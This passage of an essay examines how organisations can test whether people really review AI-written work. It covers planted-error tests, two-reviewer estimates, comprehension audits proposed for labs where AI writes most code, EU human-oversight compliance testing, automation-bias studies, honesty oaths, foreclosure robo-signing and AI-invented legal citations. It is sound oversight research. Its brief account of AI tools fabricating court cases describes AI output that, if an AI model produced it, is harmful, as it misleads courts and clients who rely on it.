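In the last test, someone puts known errors into a copy of the work and counts how many the signer finds. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s. Mills proposed it in 1972 to estimate how many errors remain in a program, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010).

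Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the company report, and the signer finds 14 of them along with seven real errors. Her detection rate on the planted errors is 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent. If she also found 70 per cent of the real errors, the report contained about 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10 of them, and about three remain.

But twenty planted errors make a small test, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for her detection rate is wide, from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. At 88 per cent, about one real error would remain, and at 46 per cent, about eight. This range also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If she finds real errors only half as often, the report originally had about 20, and about 13 remain. The 2010 spreadsheet paper cites work on software showing that planted errors gave good estimates of how many easy errors remained but poor estimates for hard ones.

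Airports have the most experience with this test. Their X-ray systems insert fake weapons into images of passengers' bags and record whether security officers notice them. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake items that one European airport showed to 728 officers over four years.

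Officers who found more of the fake items also found more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle past them. But they found a smaller share of the real items, 79 per cent on average, than of the fake ones. If a firm's reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors, they therefore probably catch a smaller share of real ones. The firm can more safely use such scores to compare reviewers or to see whether a reviewer is getting worse.

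Comparing individuals takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from skill rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, took about 100 fake items per officer. Where a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. A signer who reviews five reports a year, each with 20 planted errors, would need about two years to reach 214. For most professions, planted errors will give more information about a department than about any one signer.

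People can also learn to recognise fakes. In a 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues cite, officers at one airport thought that about a third of the fake images contained visible artefacts and looked unrealistic. A signer might recognise an error in a report as planted because its sentence is clumsier than those around it or contains a suspiciously round number. The best source of planted errors is probably a list of mistakes the same AI system made in earlier work.

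Planted errors can also help reviewers find real ones, though experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that this probably works only for errors of the same kind. Planted errors can mislead people too. Airport officers who only ever see fake images of threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake item. A firm shouldn't tell reviewers how many errors it has planted, since a reviewer who has found all 20 may stop reading.

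*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI systems' judgement in science, and a firm could test its reviewers in much the same way. The examiner first works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy of the document, and makes one known change to another copy. The reviewer then has to recompute the result from the inputs and show exactly where it goes wrong. The protocol also compares performance under a neutral instruction with performance under an explicit instruction to look for errors. If a firm's reviewers find errors only when told to look, they probably miss many in ordinary work. The verified copy also lets the firm remove the planted error after the test, so that it doesn't end up in real work.

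A reviewer can find an error without understanding it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates noticing a warning sign from interpreting it, and planted errors mainly test noticing. A proofreader could see that the report gives the renewal rate as 90 per cent on one page and 80 on another without knowing that the difference is worth $20 million. The test is much more informative if reviewers must also say what each error would change.

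When planting errors is impractical, a firm can compare what two reviewers find independently. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching some animals twice and counting the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the formula, in which *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer finds and *m* is the number both find:

Estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

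If one reviewer finds nine errors, the other finds seven and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 6 − 1, or about 12. Together they have found 11, so about one remains, and the first reviewer caught nine of about 12. This method requires a second full review, and it fails if both reviewers find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, because the large overlap makes the work look nearly clean. It also needs more people than most firms would assign. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four reviewers.

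### How a comprehension audit works

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, contains the most detailed proposal for testing whether people understand AI work. They designed it for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where AI now writes most of the code, but nobody has piloted it yet.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The research might be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have contributed, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however little they did themselves.

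The auditors work inside the company for months so that they know its systems and can see what its teams are doing. They choose some work at random, and some because it is important or new or because there are signs that people have stopped reading it. They may decide from the records that a meeting isn't necessary, unless the work was chosen at random. They prepare in secret, and the team learns of the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule the meeting, which must take place too soon for anyone to study for it. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

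The meeting has a maximum length, for which Bodkin and colleagues suggest 90 minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to analyse it or produce answers. Team members must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they approved it. The depth that the auditors expect varies with the subject:

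- **Deep understanding** of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process that the team followed, including why it made its main choices.
- **Familiarity** with the main findings and with the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** of why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

The team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can adequately answer questions about it. If a gap is in a less critical area or appeared because someone left, the team passes conditionally, with a deadline for fixing it. The team fails if it has even one critical gap.

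After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team understands it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should not be disciplined or marked down in their performance reviews. The team sees a draft of the report, can ask for corrections, and can then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

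Two fictional cases show what counts as understanding. In the first, a team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the leader says that the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though every code change had been reviewed and every automatic check had passed.

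In the second case, an engineer saw a strange result in one test, ran the test again and reported only the second result. She doesn't know what caused the first one, and when the auditor presses her she can't justify leaving it out. The team passes anyway, with recommendations, because she can describe what happened, the possible causes and what she did about them. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as poor scientific judgement, not a lack of understanding, and they want people to be able to admit it without failing the audit. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a team can pass a comprehension audit on a report that is wrong. A client relying on the report would still need somebody to verify it.

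### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work, so they need to know how large a sample would reveal a widespread problem. This table shows how many randomly chosen audits give a 50, 90 or 99 per cent chance of at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

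The middle entry is easy to check. If 10 per cent of the work would fail, each audit has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that all 22 audits find nothing is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 0.098, so the chance that at least one finds a failure is about 90 per cent. With 21 audits it would be just over 89 per cent, so 22 is the smallest number that reaches 90.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a team which doesn't understand its work always fails. If teams don't understand 10 per cent of the work and auditors catch only four in five of those cases, the failure rate is 8 per cent, and it takes 28 audits to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. Even after 22 audits without a failure, the formula from the section on long reports gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 13 per cent on the failure rate.

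A pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the time to give auditors access and train them. That is little time for a decision about how to train a leading AI model, but far too much for a routine quarterly report. A firm that wanted to examine its signers could save time by using the random selection and follow-up questions in a half-hour session covering three or four important conclusions.

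### Objections to comprehension audits

One objection is that nobody can meet the standard, because nobody fully understands large AI models. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the limited tier exempts the parts nobody can explain, and that teams understood their own designs and code before AI wrote them. This answers the objection for most software, but it is less convincing for cases like step 12 of the reactor argument, where the reasoning itself has a gap that no competent person available can fill.

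The auditors may also be too weak to fail anyone. Few organisations have the necessary expertise, and those that do currently depend on AI companies for access and often for income. The proposal relies on rules against conflicts of interest, an outside board that oversees the auditors and, ideally, a law that stops companies from choosing their own auditor. Without such a law, an auditor that blocked a major release would probably lose the contract. Bodkin and colleagues recognise much of this problem, and also expect that companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to weaken the audits. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, although neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

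Staff might cram for the meeting or secretly use AI during it. Short notice, unpredictable questions and the power to fail a team suspected of cheating should limit this. For ordinary signatures, a simpler remedy is to hold the examination before the signer signs. Cramming is then fine because a signer who studies the report to pass the examination learns it before signing.

Another objection is that the audits would make scapegoats of staff whose managers gave them more AI work than they could understand. The reply is that the company bears the consequences and the team answers collectively. This would be difficult to copy in the licensed professions, where the law holds a named person responsible. If investors' lawyers could obtain the record of a finance chief's failed examination, companies might prefer not to examine anyone. A collective pass is also a poor fit when one person signs.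 The signer should be able to defend the most important judgements personally and say who can answer for the rest.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that human understanding should remain a requirement until someone shows that AI systems can safely review AI work without people, as some researchers propose. They accept that their grading rules are immature. The pilot would check whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 per cent of the time. But if every team passed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Adding a few teams that had deliberately not studied the work they were defending would help distinguish between these explanations.

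### Testing compliance with human-oversight law

Regulators will face the same choice between tests that are easy to run and tests that are informative when the EU's rule on human oversight takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An inspector could use a checklist to see whether the company has warned its staff about automation bias and trained them, and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch the staff at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when they should and correct the outputs that need it.

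An experiment is much harder to fake than the checklist, which a company could satisfy with a slide presentation and a red button that nobody presses. Suppose ten recruiters each review 200 recommendations from a hiring tool, 20 of which are wrong. On average, they correct 12 of the wrong ones and overrule nine of the 180 right ones. The company then knows that its recruiters miss 40% of the tool's errors, and that nine of every 21 changes they make are mistakes.

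Experiments need people who know how to design them, and the results may not hold for another job or after a software update. There is also no agreed pass mark. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best available. For some errors there isn't even an agreed right answer. Whether a hiring recommendation is unfair, for example, depends on the definition of fairness, and no system can satisfy every definition at once.

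They suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where it leaves doubt. That seems sensible for a small business with a simple tool. For a system that affects thousands of people, the regulator should probably ask for an experiment whatever the checklist shows, because a checklist can't show whether anyone notices errors.

The pattern of mistakes can also show who needs to fix the problem. The EU rule is mainly about design, so it matters whether the design or the person caused a failure. If nine of the ten recruiters miss the same wrong recommendation, the screen probably hides something they needed to see. If only one misses it, that recruiter may need training or a lighter workload.

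## Writing an affirmation that changes how people review

Most signers will never face an examiner, so something else has to make them review carefully. Many rules are based on the idea that having to sign will have this effect. Experiments only partly support this idea, and two large failures show how easily people sign false statements.

### Whether accountability makes people check

People who aren't answerable for their decisions can depend heavily on automation. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students operate a simulated cockpit, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce six events, its users missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, its users followed an average of 3.92, although they knew their other instruments were always right. Overall, students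 with the aid still handled more events correctly than those without it.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability would make professional pilots more careful. Imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This may mean only that careful pilots also feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signals that had never appeared, so a signer's honest memory of what she checked may be wrong.

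Accountability had more effect on students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that students made fewer automation errors if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among accountable students. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only these two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, so the evidence is thin.

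Broader research on accountability helps explain the mixed results. Lerner (2003) describes conditions in which accountability reduces bias, does nothing or makes matters worse. According to a 1999 review that Wilkins cites, it helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves but don't know to whom. Someone who knows what the boss wants to hear can just prepare that answer. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), having to justify how they reached a judgement made people less confident but no more accurate.

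Accountability also can't supply missing knowledge. *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation* summarises research in which accountability stopped business students from giving too much weight to the latest evidence. It did not help students or auditors with the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what one already knows. Similarly, an officer who doesn't know that antifreeze reduces a cooling loop's capacity won't discover the problem by rereading the report more carefully.

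### Whether signing makes people honest

A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. In two laboratory studies, with 101 and 60 participants, people who signed at the top of a tax form overstated their earnings less than those who signed at the bottom. In a third study, of 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last, which could raise their premiums.

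Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, could not reproduce the effect in six studies with 5,794 people. Their team included all five researchers who wrote the original 2012 paper. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that investigates behavioural research, says that someone fabricated the insurance data in that paper, though the bloggers don't know for sure who. The journal has retracted the paper.

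Moving the signature therefore seems useless, but changing the words above it may help. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and experts failed to predict which would work best.

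These experiments measured whether people told the truth about something they already knew, such as how much they had earned. A signer who writes "this report is accurate" usually doesn't know whether it is, so honesty alone won't help much. An affirmation can make better use of her honesty if it covers what she did, such as whether she read page 212, because she knows that.

### Named partners and certified accounts

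British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years starting from April 2008. In 2013, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after the change. After it, companies made fewer unexplained accounting adjustments that can inflate profits, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which could also have made auditors more cautious, although Carcello and Li used comparison groups to try to rule this out.

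American audit firms have had to name the partner in a public form since 2017, but the partner doesn't personally sign the report. Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright compared audits before and after this change, using several control groups, and in 2019 reported no clear improvement in quality. Signing a report may affect partners more than being named in a form. US partners also already faced inspections and lawsuits, so there may have been less to improve. Neither study could observe how carefully partners reviewed the work.

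Studies of officers' certifications have a similar problem. In June 2002, shortly before section 302 took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Chang and colleagues found that share prices rose when companies complied, but Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors barely reacted. Both studies measured investors' reactions, not what officers did before signing.

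Cohen, Dey and Lys came closer to studying officers' behaviour. They reported in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated profits less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or discounting products to bring sales forward. Officers may have become more careful about the figures they certified while pursuing the same targets in other ways. But the Act also created a new audit regulator and increased criminal penalties, so the study can't show how much of the change was due to section 302.

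### Foreclosure affidavits at one a minute

A specific statement under oath can still become a formality. In many US states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. Lenders commonly submitted affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's loan. In 2010, it emerged that employees at several large lenders had been signing these affidavits in bulk without reading the files, a practice known as "robo-signing".

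Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a full-time job. In a Maine case, he agreed that he generally knew only the figures in an affidavit, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. He also didn't sign in front of the notary, although the notary certified that he had.

Most of the borrowers were behind on their payments. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found the borrowers in them seriously delinquent. But a court relied on the affidavit because the signer was supposed to have checked the loan records. When the signer hadn't, a borrower whose payments the lender had recorded wrongly lost that protection.

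In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion over this and other abuses. It required affidavits to explain how the signer knew the facts. It also required servicers to employ enough people and give them reasonable time, and it banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. The staffing and pay rules were probably as important as the wording, because nobody can honestly swear to 10,000 files a month, however the affidavit is worded.

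### Invented cases in court

Whenever lawyers file a document in a US federal court, they already certify under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports their arguments. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

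Lawyers have kept relying on AI-invented material. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. It mainly covers cases where the court found or implied that someone had relied on it, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. The count rose from 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

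Many of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 US cases in the database in October and found that 587 involved a lawyer:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The worldwide total for all filers has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem, all things considered. If he is right about the tools, the fall is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. Tools made for lawyers still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, though newer versions may do better.

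Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600. If skipping the check carries a 1 per cent chance of a $3,000 penalty, the expected penalty is only $30. Embarrassment, a lost case or a suspension would be much worse, but a lawyer who trusts the tool may not expect any of them.

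Florida responded by making the certification more specific. People who signed documents filed in the state's courts already had to represent that they had read them and that, to the best of their knowledge, there were good grounds for them. Since 15 June, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) has also required signers to represent that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". This applies to people without lawyers as well, and courts can punish a false representation with penalties including contempt and dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy.

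The new clause improves on a general promise of diligence because it leaves out the words "to the best of my knowledge", so a lawyer can't satisfy it by not checking. It is also easy to test, because anyone can check whether a case exists. It applies to every filing, so nobody has to prove that AI was involved. There is no evidence yet on whether it has reduced the number of invented cases.

But a lawyer can cite real cases and still misrepresent what they decided. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500, but the firm was not sanctioned. If Florida's judges read "accurately cited" as covering only names and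 page numbers, lawyers may check those and neglect the reasoning.

### Blame without control

A more demanding affirmation could also be unfair to the person who signs it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

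One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. A signature can mislead similarly if it shows only that a document reached a reviewer.

If a junior manager has an hour to approve a long report, adding "I checked the key figures" to the form doesn't give them more time. It mainly gives the company someone to blame if the figures are wrong.

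One reply is that somebody has to be answerable, and that excusing signers who lack control would encourage signers to avoid having control. Another is that many signers have more control than Elish's operators. A finance chief can delay a filing, hire more staff or refuse to sign, and is paid partly for taking that responsibility.

Both replies work for the finance chief but not for the junior manager. Elish's warning is about a mismatch between blame and control, which an organisation can fix by giving the signer more control or less blame. If the manager gets a week, access to the source records and the power to stop the report, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for how they use these. If the company won't provide these things, it should bear the responsibility.

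### A model affirmation

The signer of the AI-written company report, which values the business at $90 million, could write something like this:

> I approve this report, which an AI system wrote, and I accept responsibility for it. I read all 300 pages, which took 15 hours. A colleague chose 300 of the report's 3,000 checkable statements at random, and I compared each with its source. This took 10 hours, and I found no errors. In my last test, I found 14 of 20 planted errors. I also checked the 60 statements that I think matter most to the valuation, and recalculated the renewal rate from the customer lists. This took another 10 hours, and I found no errors. I did not check the remaining statements against their sources. I relied on a surveyor's valuation of the buildings. I checked her qualifications and compared her assumptions with the rent records, but I did not repeat her work. I can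 explain, without AI, why the existing customers are worth $40 million and how the valuation would change if fewer of them renewed. The surveyor can answer questions about the buildings. I don't know how many customers will leave when their three-year contracts end. I had enough time for this review and was free to refuse to sign.

A client learns much more from this than from "I have reviewed this report":

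| What the client may ask | "I have reviewed this report" | The model affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the signer read all of it? | Perhaps | Yes |
| How much did she check against sources? | It doesn't say | A random tenth, and the 60 statements she thought most important |
| How good is she at finding errors? | It doesn't say | She found 70 per cent in a small test |
| Who can explain the value of the buildings? | Presumably the signer | The surveyor |
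| What is still uncertain? | It doesn't say | What customers will do when their contracts end |
| How could someone show that the statement is false? | With difficulty, since skimming might count as reviewing | By comparing it with the records, or by questioning her |

The model affirmation should affect the review mainly if the signer sees the blank form before she starts. She then knows that she will have to say what she checked and answer questions about the valuation, and she can plan her week accordingly. This fits the finding that accountability works best when people expect it before they decide. If the form arrives with the finished report on Friday afternoon, she can only describe what she has already done or make something up.

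Not every affirmation should be this long. A doctor renewing a mild skin cream could write, "I checked the patient's allergies and last prescription, but not the rest of the record." For a footbridge, the engineer should also list the decisions she made herself and name the person who independently checked the connections.

A candid affirmation carries legal risk. If investors sue over a false registration statement, a director's written admission of having checked only a tenth of it would help their case. A director may therefore prefer the vaguer sentence, and companies' lawyers will probably recommend it. The candid version also can't replace the fixed wording of the section 302 certification. A company could still use it internally to record what the officer did before certifying, but a court might order the company to hand it over. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting an honest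 account of a reasonable review count in the signer's favour.

Disclosure could also become an excuse for skipping review. A signer who writes "I checked nothing" has told the truth, but that shouldn't be enough to approve a bridge. The organisation needs to decide in advance how much review each kind of work requires, based on how harmful and how reversible an error would be.

### What the affirmation needs behind it

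The foreclosure affidavits were quite specific, and employees signed them anyway, so better wording won't be enough.

The reviewer should keep records during the review, since the pilots who misremembered their instruments were probably sincere. For the company report, the file should contain the version she read, the sampled statements, the source she compared each one with, and any errors she found. A colleague or a random number generator should choose the sample, not the signer or the AI system that wrote the report. The file should also show what she asked the AI system to explain, so that an examiner can ask her about the same points without the system's help.

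A workload limit can start with the review hours each signer claims. The review took 35 hours, so a signer who affirms three such reports in one week is claiming 105 hours of work. Somebody should add up these claims every month. When the total exceeds the hours available, the organisation has to assign more reviewers, accept less AI work or openly lower the standard for work where that is acceptable.

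Signers need a way to refuse that doesn't go through the person whose deadline is at risk. A signer at a consulting firm might send her refusal to the head of quality, who would have to answer it in writing before anyone else could sign. The next signer should see the refusal too. Otherwise, the project manager can ask around until somebody agrees. The firm should also count refusals. If nobody has refused any of the last 500 reports, either the AI system is excellent or people don't feel free to say no, and the firm could plant errors in some reports to help find out which.

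Signers should be penalised for false statements about their review, whether or not the report turns out to be right. A signer who does what the organisation requires and describes her review honestly should not be penalised for missing an error. If a manager assigned more work than anyone could review, the penalty should fall on the manager or the company.

Checking affirmations more often is usually better than making penalties harsher. At $150 an hour, skipping the 35-hour review saves $5,250 of the signer's time. If an examiner questions one in 20 signers at random and always exposes a false affirmation when questioning its signer, a fine must exceed $105,000 to outweigh that saving. If the examiner questions one in four, the threshold falls to $21,000. Few employees could pay the larger fine, and few firms would impose it. Examining every fourth signer for half an hour costs little by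 comparison. Losing the right to sign may also worry professionals more than a fine.

### How each element could become routine

Any part of the affirmation can turn into a habit, and AI makes this easier because a model can fill in the whole form:

| Element | How it could become routine | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Parts read | The signer scrolls to the end, or a model drafts "I read all 300 pages" | Ask about something on a random page |
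| Sample | She checks the easiest statements, or glances at each source | Have someone else draw the sample and plant errors in it |
| Reliance | The form lists the same surveyor every time, even when her report is out of date | Require a reason that is specific to this report |
| Time spent | She leaves the document open over lunch, or always enters 35 hours | Compare the times with her calendar and other work |
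| Questions she can answer | She memorises an AI-written explanation | Change an input and ask what happens |
| Records | Software produces a neat file that nobody opens | Have an outsider repeat a few of the checks |
| Workload limit | Managers raise it whenever work piles up | Require someone outside the project to approve increases, and publish them |
| Right to refuse | Everyone knows that refusing harms a career | Track what happens to people who refuse |
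| Penalties | The company pays every fine, or never imposes one | Suspend the right to sign, and report how often this happens |

Rewriting the form every few months would stop people from copying old answers, but it would also annoy them and make reports harder to compare. It is probably better to keep the form and vary the questions an examiner asks. The signer should also write the answers herself. If a model drafts them from the activity log, they may be accurate, but she will lose the chance to notice that she can't explain the valuation.

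Nobody has tested an affirmation like this one, and the oath experiments suggest that guessing which wording will work is unreliable. A firm could randomly give half its signers the short sentence and half the long form before they start reviewing, then plant errors in both groups' reports. It would need about 400 planted errors in each group, or 20 reports with 20 errors each, to reliably detect an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of errors found. In practice it would need more, because one careless signer can miss many errors. The firm should also record how long the reviews take. If the long form adds five hours and signers catch no more errors, the firm should use those hours for a second reviewer.
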